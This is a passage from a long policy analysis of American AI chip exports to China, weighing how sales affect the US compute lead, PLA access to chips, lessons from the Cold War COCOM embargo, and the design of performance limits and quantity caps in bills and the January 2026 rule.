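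These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a chip sale would shorten the American lead. An advantage of 16 to one is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each adds about 3.25 months to the lead, or 1.6 months once distillation has halved the lead. A million H200s would raise China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents by 22%, a little over a quarter of a doubling, and shrink the American lead by two to four weeks. Three million H200s would shrink it by five to ten weeks.

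The estimate assumes that China would spread the new chips as widely as the old ones. If a company with 200,000 H100-equivalents received all one million H200s, it would have six times as much computing power as before. By the same rule, it would gain about eight months on its American competitors, not counting distillation. How China distributes the chips could therefore matter more than how many it buys.

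Distillation only partly substitutes for chips. It brings a follower closer to the leader but is unlikely to help it overtake the leader, and American companies are working to stop the practice. The follower also needs chips to run the copied model for its customers.

### When a small gain might compound

The main objection to trading even a few weeks for leverage over China is that AI systems are beginning to do AI research. If better AI produces still better AI, China could turn a small gain in computing power or time into a large gain in capability.

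An invented scale of capability shows the effect. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months behind has half the leader's capability, and catching up by one month would raise its share to 56%. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, a country six months behind has only 1/64 of the leader's capability, and catching up by one month would double its share to 1/32.

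In the deterrence inequality, A is the strength that sales give the rival before a crisis. If research compounds in this way, A could be large, and China would gain it early. A later cutoff could not undo that gain, because China would keep the models and methods it had developed with the chips.

Dario Amodei is a leading proponent of this case against sales. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he argues that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have time to slow down and make AI safe. If they slowed down by more than their lead, they would be overtaken. On this view, a sale that shortens the United States' lead by one month takes away a month that American companies could have spent on testing.

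The paper *2028*, by Amodei's company Anthropic, describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped distillation, and the democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic thinks acting now could secure a 12-to-24-month lead. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

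Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. If the lead should always be larger, the United States could never safely slow down or sell.

Compounding also does not make every sale dangerous. In the example, a country with 1/32 of the leader's capability is still far behind, and the extra month might not change the outcome. The month matters most if the two countries are close or the leader intends to slow down.

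The risk of selling chips to China depends largely on when AI takes over most AI research. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that if this happens by about 2028, the American advantage in chips will be decisive. If it happens in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, because it will have had time to develop its own chips. Someone who expects the change soon should therefore worry most about sales in the next two years, which is also when Chinese buyers most need American chips.

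### Adoption and Chinese substitutes

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that capability alone will decide how much AI changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because they have to change how they work before they can use it well. They hold this view even though they expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. If they are right, a six-month lead in the best model would matter less than a gap of years in how widely countries use AI.

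The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that export controls are poorly suited to slowing AI progress that comes from industrial use. Chinese factories that use AI generate data that companies can use to improve their systems. Export controls hinder open models less as those models need less computing to run.

This view gives less reason to fear a sudden, decisive lead, but chip sales could still do harm. Wide use of AI takes a lot of inference, which the H20 handled well. If adoption sets the pace, a chip that serves millions of users may strengthen China more than one that trains a slightly better model. But the benefit would come gradually, so a cutoff would interrupt more of it.

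Chinese developers are also moving some of their work to Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to use Chinese chips for training as well. The delivery company Meituan has reported training a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

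Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips could eventually perform better than their specifications suggest as Chinese developers gain experience with them. But it judges that this process is at an early stage and that the software is still years behind Nvidia's.

How long American sales remain important depends on how quickly Chinese output grows. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A million H200s would exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output but equal only 6% to 8% of its 2030 output. By then, selling them would strengthen China much less, and threatening to stop would give the United States much less leverage.

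## How access strengthens a rival's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can benefit from American chips in three ways, and a limit on total sales to China affects each differently. Military units can buy or rent chips themselves. A military laboratory may need only eight, while a Chinese AI company may want hundreds of thousands. Civilian companies and universities can use chips to develop models and do research that the PLA then adopts. Chips can also make Chinese industry as a whole better at designing and producing things, including weapons.

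| How the PLA benefits | Chips involved | What a national export limit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Military units buy or rent chips | From eight to a few thousand per project | Raise prices and cause delays |
| Companies and universities work for the PLA | Thousands to train a model, a few to adapt it | Delay new models, but not take back published ones |
| Industry as a whole improves | Hundreds of thousands or more | Slow adoption, unless buyers smuggle or rent instead |

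### Purchases by the armed forces

Some PLA tender notices specify the chips the unit wants. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more than 540 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 name an AI chip by model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, though Washington has barred its sale to China since October 2022. In January 2024 a cyber unit sought A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2015.

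McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports, for example, that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. In July another buyer wanted a server with H20s for simulations that could help design weapons.

Procurement requests and contract awards show what military units wanted and who agreed to supply it, but they don't prove that the chips arrived. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that some attempted purchases may have failed, and WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Even if he is right,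 procurement records cannot show whether the equipment made Chinese forces more effective.

The evidence is better for actual purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work for the armed forces, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that its management school bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* describes a September notice for two more, bought by the cybersecurity school. The notices for both purchases have since disappeared from the internet.

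The management school paid about $65,600 per chip, roughly 2.4 times the usual price of $27,000, so export controls seem to have raised the price of the chips without keeping them out. Renting was much cheaper. In January the cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s, and each contract cost about as much as one chip bought in October. Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s under the new American licences, so those servers probably either contained smuggled chips or were outside mainland China.

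Military demand looks small beside the civilian trade. If each of WireScreen's 540 records had led to the delivery of one eight-chip server, the buyers would have received 4,320 chips in seven years. That is about 0.5% of the 879,000 chips that Washington approved for China in six months. Some contracts were much larger, but even ten times as many chips would be about 5% of that total. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that a 90% cut in smuggled chips would still have left the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s, more than enough for the PLA.

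A national export limit can therefore slow military purchases and raise their price, but it cannot prevent them while China has a large civilian stock. For the same reason, threatening a cutoff would put little pressure on military laboratories.

Nvidia dismisses the idea that the PLA depends on its chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* describes a Bloomberg review that found at least seven military-linked universities seeking access to H200s, but no proof that they had obtained them or broken export rules. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg it was "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had "millions to spare" of its own chips. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, another spokesperson said advanced AI systems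 usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement records show.

A few dozen chips cannot train a leading model, as Nvidia says, but Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or developing autonomous weapons. China does not have millions of chips to spare, because Huawei cannot meet its civilian orders. But China could still give the PLA priority, and BusinessWorld reported in October 2025 that PLA affiliates also sought and used Huawei chips. Without American chips, the affiliates could probably do much of the same work, but more slowly.

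### Civilian companies and universities

DeepSeek's models show how second-tier chips can help the PLA even if no military unit buys any. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) obtained Nvidia documents about the training of DeepSeek's V3 on H800s and described them in a letter to the Commerce Department. Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 58 days on 2,000 H800s.

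The letter acknowledges that DeepSeek appeared to be a civilian laboratory at the time and was not on any American blacklist. The PLA became more interested after DeepSeek released its models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on these models. McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for systems to analyse flight paths, direct groups of unmanned vehicles and carry out "psychological attack". The committee also cites reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners have begun using DeepSeek.

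These documents establish that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models and has used some of them, but claims about combat go beyond this evidence. In an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that China could sell Iran AI-enabled drone swarms that would threaten American or Israeli forces. He gave no example of this happening.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users. Nvidia could not have given such an assurance reliably about DeepSeek, because the PLA can use a published model without having the chips that trained it. Moolenaar blames China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology. Suppliers also serve both civilian and military customers. The Wire China found that Nvidia's Chinese partners had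 won contracts from five of the Seven Sons and from a PLA unit, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

A national chip limit has more effect while a developer is still training a model, because training can take thousands of chips. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a million H200s might bring the PLA each new model two to four weeks sooner. Once a developer publishes the model, the PLA can run it on a small number of chips from any manufacturer, and would keep it even if chip sales later stopped.

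### Industry as a whole

The PLA wants to use AI in logistics and command as well as in weapons, and calls this programme "intelligentised warfare". AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a congressional commission expects the programme to depend on the most advanced chips. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to find American ships and submarines, help officers make decisions, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the requests had small budgets, and none was for a major weapons system, which suggests that the PLA was still experimenting.

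Routine use across the armed forces, shipyards and arms factories would need far more chips than these experiments. A limit on total sales could slow that expansion, but most of the lost computing power would have gone to civilian uses. Strider (2025) linked at least 88 of the 856 organisations building China's AI data centres (about 10%) to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. The count does not measure what share of the computing power these organisations control or how much of it the PLA uses.

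The Soviet Union used Western equipment in its Kama River truck plant, which U.S. officials had considered non-strategic. In 1979, Soviet units used trucks from the plant to invade Afghanistan.

### What COCOM achieved

COCOM's embargo, which lasted from 1949 to 1994, is the longest test of whether denying a rival technology can hold back its military. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a serious military threat, though it may have done more to preserve the West's technological lead.

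Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno collect the main estimates in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed progress.

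The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The mid-1970s figure is so much larger than Mountain's that the two probably measured different things. Both estimates came from a department that favoured strong controls, and neither shows how large the lead would have been without COCOM.

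The Soviet Union had many ways around the embargo. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology. COCOM's members also approved thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. In one case, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. These machines probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

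### Toshiba's milling machines

The best-known breach of the embargo began in April 1981, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine arranged to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each could shape a submarine propeller 30 feet across, and a smoother propeller makes less noise. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that the machines could move along nine axes at once, while COCOM barred those with three or more. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines had only two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers and software. Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines in 1983.

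Critics alleged that the sales made Soviet submarines 20 times quieter and cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. That range is too wide to give much idea of the real cost.

The Soviet Union had begun concentrating on quieter submarines around 1975, several years before it bought Toshiba's machines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). It also had other help. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, gave it information that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger believed had led to significant gains in naval warfare, according to USNI News (2014). A Norwegian investigation found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of these machines went to military plants.

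American officials had their own reasons to stress the damage. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's professional journal, reports that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The machines may well have helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but nobody has established how much they contributed.

If the machines did help, a national quota that only reduced the number sold might have made no difference, because eight were enough for a shipyard.

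### Know-how and the ability to use it

In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the United States should guard design and manufacturing know-how more closely than finished products. A country that buys a product can use it, but one that learns to make it can also produce more and develop the next version. By this reasoning, selling propellers or AI chips is less dangerous than selling the machines that make them.

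AI chips don't fit neatly into the Bucy Report's distinction between products and know-how, because they are finished products that a developer can use to make models and learn better methods. Nvidia's engineering help to DeepSeek is closer to what worried Bucy. DeepSeek learned from it how to get more from each chip, a benefit that could remain after the chips wore out.

The report's approach is also hard to limit. The panel wanted to control even widespread commercial uses of computers, because experience with them would increase the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. After the report, the Defense Department listed 15 broad areas of critical technology, including computer networks, software and sensors.

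Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. The Soviet military was reasonably innovative, but it gained little from civilian industry.

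China's companies are much better than Soviet enterprises were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, as DeepSeek did with the H800. This makes each chip sold to China more valuable to the PLA than a comparable sale would have been to the Soviet military, which strengthens the case for denial. But China can also develop its own replacements sooner than the Soviet Union could, so the benefits of denial may not last as long. COCOM's record cannot show which effect is larger.

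### When the crisis comes

Technology strengthens a military only after engineers turn it into something soldiers can use. Toshiba Machine's first sale dates from April 1981, but the Soviet Union had installed only two of the four machines by December 1983. The four machines from the second sale were not all working until late 1984, and workers still had to cut propellers and fit them to submarines. Chips that help engineers design a new aircraft or missile may take even longer to affect the military balance.

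A military can adopt software much faster. DeepSeek released its best-known model in January 2025, and by March a military unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training system that would work with it. Probasco and colleagues found that PLA requests for AI systems often allowed three to six months for delivery. A trial system may still need years of testing and training before commanders will rely on it in a war.

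Selling aids deterrence if *p* × (added *L*) > *A*, the test given earlier, but both sides change over time. The table uses invented figures for steady sales that begin today, with *p* at 0.4. The added loss from a cutoff grows as the rival comes to depend on the chips, then shrinks as it finds substitutes. The military benefit comes later and eventually shrinks too, because by then the rival could have made similar chips itself.

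| Crisis comes after | Added *L* | *p* × added *L* | *A* | Effect of selling on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 2 | 0 | Adds 2 |
| 2 years | 100 | 40 | 10 | Adds 30 |
| 5 years | 60 | 24 | 40 | Subtracts 16 |
| 10 years | 10 | 4 | 15 | Subtracts 11 |

In this example, selling helps most if the crisis comes after two years, when the buyer relies on the chips but has gained little military strength from them. If a government is sure that a crisis will come after either two years or five, selling strengthens deterrence on average when the chance of a crisis at two years is above about 35%.

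The result depends heavily on how quickly the PLA can use the technology. If software raised *A* to 45 within two years, selling would weaken deterrence even at the earlier date. This helps explain why a government that expects war soon might still prefer denial, as Pham and Scholten suggest. It would have to believe that the chips would help the rival quickly, because a slow benefit would arrive after the war.

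Stopping sales early can end the seller's leverage while leaving the rival stronger. If the seller supplies chips for two years and then stops for good, the rival will still have much of the added strength in a crisis in the fifth year, but no further shipments to lose. The trade in H20s and H200s now looks much like this, since China still has most of the H20s it bought and Nvidia has stopped shipping both chips.

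## Where to set performance limits and quantity caps

A government that wants a rival to keep buying chips without catching up can limit how good each chip is, how many the rival buys, or both. American officials and legislators have proposed several such limits since 2025. Some define the permitted chip relative to what China can make, and others relative to what American buyers already have.

### Moolenaar's proposal

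John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed one of the most detailed designs for export limits in his August 2025 letter. Every year, American intelligence agencies would assess how good China's AI chips were and how many it could make. The Commerce Department would identify the most advanced chip that China could produce "at a commercially relevant scale". American companies could then sell China chips that were at most "a marginal improvement" on it.

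Officials would compare the chips on total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, the speed of their connections to other chips, and performance density (processing performance relative to chip size). Including memory bandwidth would make it harder to design another H20.

Moolenaar called this limit a rolling technical threshold. Because China could still buy enormous numbers of permitted chips, he proposed a quantity cap as well. China's total computing power, from both the chips it made and the chips it bought, could be no more than 10% of America's, and Commerce could refuse licences to enforce this. He would also have applied the performance limit to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

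Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "fourth best" standard ties the limit to American progress instead. If Nvidia's chips become about 1.6 times as fast each year, the fourth-best chip improves at roughly that pace even when Huawei's chips do not improve. Moolenaar's limit would rise only when Chinese mass production improved.

### What the SCALE Act changed

Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, replaced the letter's vaguer terms with numbers.

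| | August 2025 letter | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Best permitted chip | "A marginal improvement" over China's best mass-produced chip | At most 110% of that chip's performance |
| Mass production | "A commercially relevant scale" | Enough to meet 25% of yearly demand in China and other restricted countries |
| If no Chinese chip qualifies | Not specified | Commerce refuses all sales |
| Cap on total computing power | 10% of America's | 5% of America's, including rented computing |
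| Lowering the performance limit | Not specified | Only to meet a specific security threat |

Nvidia's H200 would fail the 110% test against Huawei's 910C on both processing power and memory bandwidth. The H20 would fail too if officials applied the test to each measure separately, since its memory bandwidth is 25% higher than the 910C's.

The 910C might not qualify. If officials took DIGITIMES's forecast of 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips as total demand for 2026, a single model would need sales of 530,000 to qualify. If they added the 3.4 million American chips for which sellers sought licences, it would need about 1.4 million, nearly Huawei's entire output. If the only model to qualify were a version of the Ascend 950 with half an H100's processing power and slower memory, American companies could sell chips only slightly better than that, with less than half the H20's memory bandwidth.

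The 5% cap is stricter still. Estimates put America's computing power at about seven to 16 times China's, so China already has between 6% and 14% as much as America. On any of these estimates, Commerce would presume that it should refuse every licence. The bill's stated policy includes crowding out Chinese chipmakers with American hardware, but in 2026 it would in effect have blocked sales of that hardware.

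The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended the bill in a report that April, arguing that a fixed line between permitted and prohibited chips left too much room for workarounds. The bill has made little progress since. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors, and PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) shows it still in committee. It was not among the three chip bills congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence package in early December.

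### The January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department had already chosen a different design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. By default, officials used to refuse licences to send such chips to China. They now decide case by case, provided the exporter meets several conditions.

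| Condition | Effect on leverage | Effect on China's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Officials can refuse the next licence without a new rule, but buyers cannot predict refusals | Depends on how strict officials are |
| Performance limit | Buyers get a chip better than Huawei's, which they would miss | Keeps out Nvidia's best chips |
| Sales of no more than 50% of American volume | Leaves buyers wanting more | Limits the total |
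| No delay to American orders | Gives officials a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with China's conduct | Would stop most sales if officials enforced it strictly |
| Buyer checks | May put off buyers who do not want to reveal their customers | Hard to enforce inside China |
| Testing in the United States | Brings chips through American territory, where officials can stop them | Catches chips that exceed their stated performance |
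| 25% duty | Raises the price and gives the US Treasury a stake in continued sales | Buyers get fewer chips for their money |

The 50% cap limits the combined TPP of each product shipped to China to half that of the same product shipped to American customers since it went on sale. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If Washington also licensed the H100 and every other chip the rule covers, the total would reach 2.3 million.

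Officials later considered a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Washington had approved sales to ten companies (Financial Express, 2026), so together they could still have bought 750,000. The limit would mainly have prevented one company from getting most of the chips. By the rough method used earlier, a developer with 200,000 H100-equivalents would gain about eight months on its American competitors from a million H200s, but only about six weeks from 75,000.

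The hardest condition to meet honestly requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from American users. But CNAS notes that the head of TSMC had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and that one of the main memory suppliers had sold out through 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* concludes that faithful enforcement would block most or all sales, while loose enforcement would leave the original security concerns unaddressed.

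Buyers must also describe how they will prevent military and other banned users from using the chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that officials would struggle to audit these safeguards once the chips were in China. It adds that close monitoring gives Beijing a security reason to prefer Chinese chips. A condition meant to limit military use could therefore shorten the period in which China depends on American supply.

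Washington could also use the testing requirement to hold up chip shipments quickly in a crisis. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment, and the Bureau can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Withdrawing approval would not affect chips already in China.

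Testing also makes the duty possible, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but chips that come from Taiwan for testing are imports. A White House proclamation imposed a 25% duty on them, with an exemption for chips bound for American data centres. Importers can often reclaim duties when they re-export goods, but Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) says this duty allows no refunds. If the duty applied to a price of $27,000 per chip, selling 850,000 H200s would bring the Treasury about $5.7 billion. Cutting off sales would end that income, which makes the threat to do so slightly less believable.

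### When quantity undoes a performance limit

Suppose China makes a million chips a year, each with a performance of 1, and American companies may sell it chips with a performance of up to 1.1. If they sell it three million a year at that limit, China gets 3.3 million units of computing power from imports and one million from its own factories. That is more than four times what it would have had alone, even though every imported chip is within the limit.

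A developer can often replace a few excellent chips with a larger number of good ones. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that Chinese companies could use H200s to match the performance of leading American supercomputers, though training would cost about 50% more. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s, about a third of what the January rule might allow China to buy, would have put DeepSeek level with SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026.

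A quantity cap has a different weakness if it rises with the American market. In the invented example below, America starts with ten times China's computing power, and American buyers then double their total twice. The table compares three caps. For the two that count only imports, it leaves out any new Chinese chips.

| | At the start | After America adds 100 | After America adds another 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
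| American total | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| China buys half as much as America adds | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| China may have 10% of America's total | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| China may buy 5 in each period | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Under the 50% cap, America's lead shrinks from 10 to one to 2.5 to one, and would keep falling towards two to one. The 10% cap preserves the ratio, but China's total still quadruples. Preserving the ratio may be enough to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, but it does less to limit military uses that need a certain amount of computing power, regardless of how much America has. A fixed quota widens the lead, but sales soon become too small a share of China's supply to give much leverage.

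The H200 has avoided most of this problem because American buyers have moved on to newer chips, so the number that China may buy has nearly stopped rising. Applying the same formula to those newer chips would be dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that a 50% cap on Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, could let China buy 2.5 million in 2027. China would then add more than ten times as much computing power that year as it could with Chinese chips alone.

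AI Frontiers proposes permitting only chips that match China's own and aiming for an overall American lead of about eight or nine to one. This would allow more sales than Moolenaar's 10% cap, and far more than the SCALE Act, without letting the lead fall towards two to one.

### The reward for Chinese progress

Rhodium Group fears that a sliding scale would reward China for catching up. The size of that reward depends on how many chips China imports. Suppose China imports one chip for each one it makes, and Washington permits imports at 110% of the Chinese chip's performance. If Huawei doubles its chip's performance from 1 to 2, the performance of the permitted import rises from 1.1 to 2.2. China then gains 1 from each chip it makes and 1.1 from each chip it imports. Under a fixed limit, it would gain only the 1 from each chip it makes, so the sliding scale more than doubles the benefit of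 Huawei's advance.

A cap on China's total computing power works against this incentive. Once China reaches the cap, any computing power its own factories add leaves less room for imports. Huawei's advance would then let China buy better chips, but fewer of them. Rhodium Group's objection is therefore much stronger against a performance limit alone than against Moolenaar's combination of a limit and a cap.

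The incentive is probably small in practice. Beijing launched the largest round of its chip fund in 2024, when Washington's limit was fixed and offered no such reward. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so access to better American chips does not seem to be its main reason for supporting Huawei.

Combining a performance limit with a quantity cap also weakens leverage. If the best permitted chip is only 10% better than Huawei's, a Chinese buyer loses little quality in a cutoff. The loss would come mainly from having fewer chips, and the cap limits that loss too. As Chinese output grows towards the cap, imports shrink to almost nothing.

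### Estimating Chinese output

A sliding scale tied to Chinese production needs reliable production figures. The letter relied on the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new chip controls, says Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Part of the gap may come from processors that TSMC made, which count as shipments but not as Chinese manufacturing. The SCALE Act excludes chips made outside China, so officials would need to know where each processor was made.

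Forecasts for 2026 have changed just as much. In January, CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s this year and calculated that the 50% cap would allow imports of about twice domestic output. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would make the equivalent of 880,000 H200s in processing power. At that level, the permitted imports would be about equal to domestic output.

Such errors can determine whether a cap allows any sales. If America's lead is seven to one, China already exceeds Moolenaar's 10% cap and can buy nothing. If the lead is 16 to one and China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, it could add about 2.8 million H200s before reaching the cap.

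AI Frontiers warns that a yearly estimate makes mistakes more harmful, because officials would use one wrong figure to approve or refuse a whole year's orders. Chips approved by mistake would keep working for years. The SCALE Act would make an overestimate of Chinese chips even harder to correct, because it generally forbids lowering the performance limit.

The 25% test could also produce sudden cutoffs. If a Chinese chip met 26% of demand one year and 24% the next, and no other chip qualified, Commerce would have to refuse all sales. This could happen if Huawei introduced a better model and split its production between the old chip and the new one. China would then lose its supply without having done anything Washington wanted to deter.

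### Lobbying and repeated changes

American chipmakers gain from a higher limit, and a yearly review gives them a regular occasion to ask for one. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made them serve American customers before Chinese ones. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Congress dropped it from the defence package after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Washington also raised the permitted grade quickly that year, agreeing to H20 sales in July and to sales of the far more powerful H200 in December, although Huawei had made no comparable advance in those five months.

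Lobbying sometimes fails. ChinaTalk recorded President Trump suggesting in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, but he has since repeatedly supported keeping Blackwells out of China. In December 2026 congressional leaders approved restrictions that Nvidia had opposed.

Raising or lowering the limits makes future supply less certain. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) complained that Washington had penalised Nvidia by changing the rules after the company designed chips to comply with them. Chinese buyers face the same risk, and Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that this is why they also buy Huawei's chips.

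If each yearly review has a 5% chance of ending sales for reasons unrelated to China's conduct, the chance of such a cutoff over four years is about 19%. With a 15% yearly risk, it is 48%. If China expects a 90% chance of a cutoff after an attack, raising the yearly risk from 5% to 15% lowers *p* in the deterrence inequality from 0.71 to 0.42, so each dollar of dependence deters about 40% less.

Neither the SCALE Act nor the January rule specifies a Chinese action that would end sales, or guarantees that sales will continue if China refrains from it. Both base sales on chip performance, production and American demand. Either design would give Washington much leverage only if it stated its political conditions separately and rarely cut off sales for other reasons.

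### A fixed limit compared

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills cleared for the defence package, would set fixed limits. The version that a House committee passed in January 2026 would require Commerce to refuse exports of any chip substantially more powerful than the H200, and to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale of chips in the H200's class. Commerce would also have to refuse any chip in that class that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design another product to fall just below the higher limit.

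Such a limit does not rise when Huawei improves, and officials can apply it without knowing how many chips China makes. It can also make policy steadier. The committee's version would have kept the limits in place for at least 24 months after the administration gave Congress an AI strategy, and Eastland reports that the December version would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. But the January version would also have cancelled existing licences, cutting off Chinese buyers again for reasons unrelated to China's conduct.

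A steady limit helps preserve leverage only while the permitted chip is worth buying. In late 2025, Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but it has since promised a comparable chip in the first quarter of 2027. An 18-month limit adopted at the end of 2026 would run until mid-2028, outlasting the H200's advantage by about six months on the old schedule and by more than a year on the new one. American companies might still have more chips to sell, but a buyer who lost access to them could replace each one with a Chinese chip of similar quality. The gap between the permitted chip and Nvidia's best would also keep widening, so chipmakers would have more to gain each year from persuading Congress to raise the limit.

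A strict limit can also help competitors in other countries. A 1998 law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, so buyers could avoid the rules. China has fewer foreign alternatives for AI chips, because American companies design the best ones and American export rules also cover many chips made abroad. A fixed chip limit is therefore more likely to send Chinese buyers to Huawei than to a supplier in a third country.
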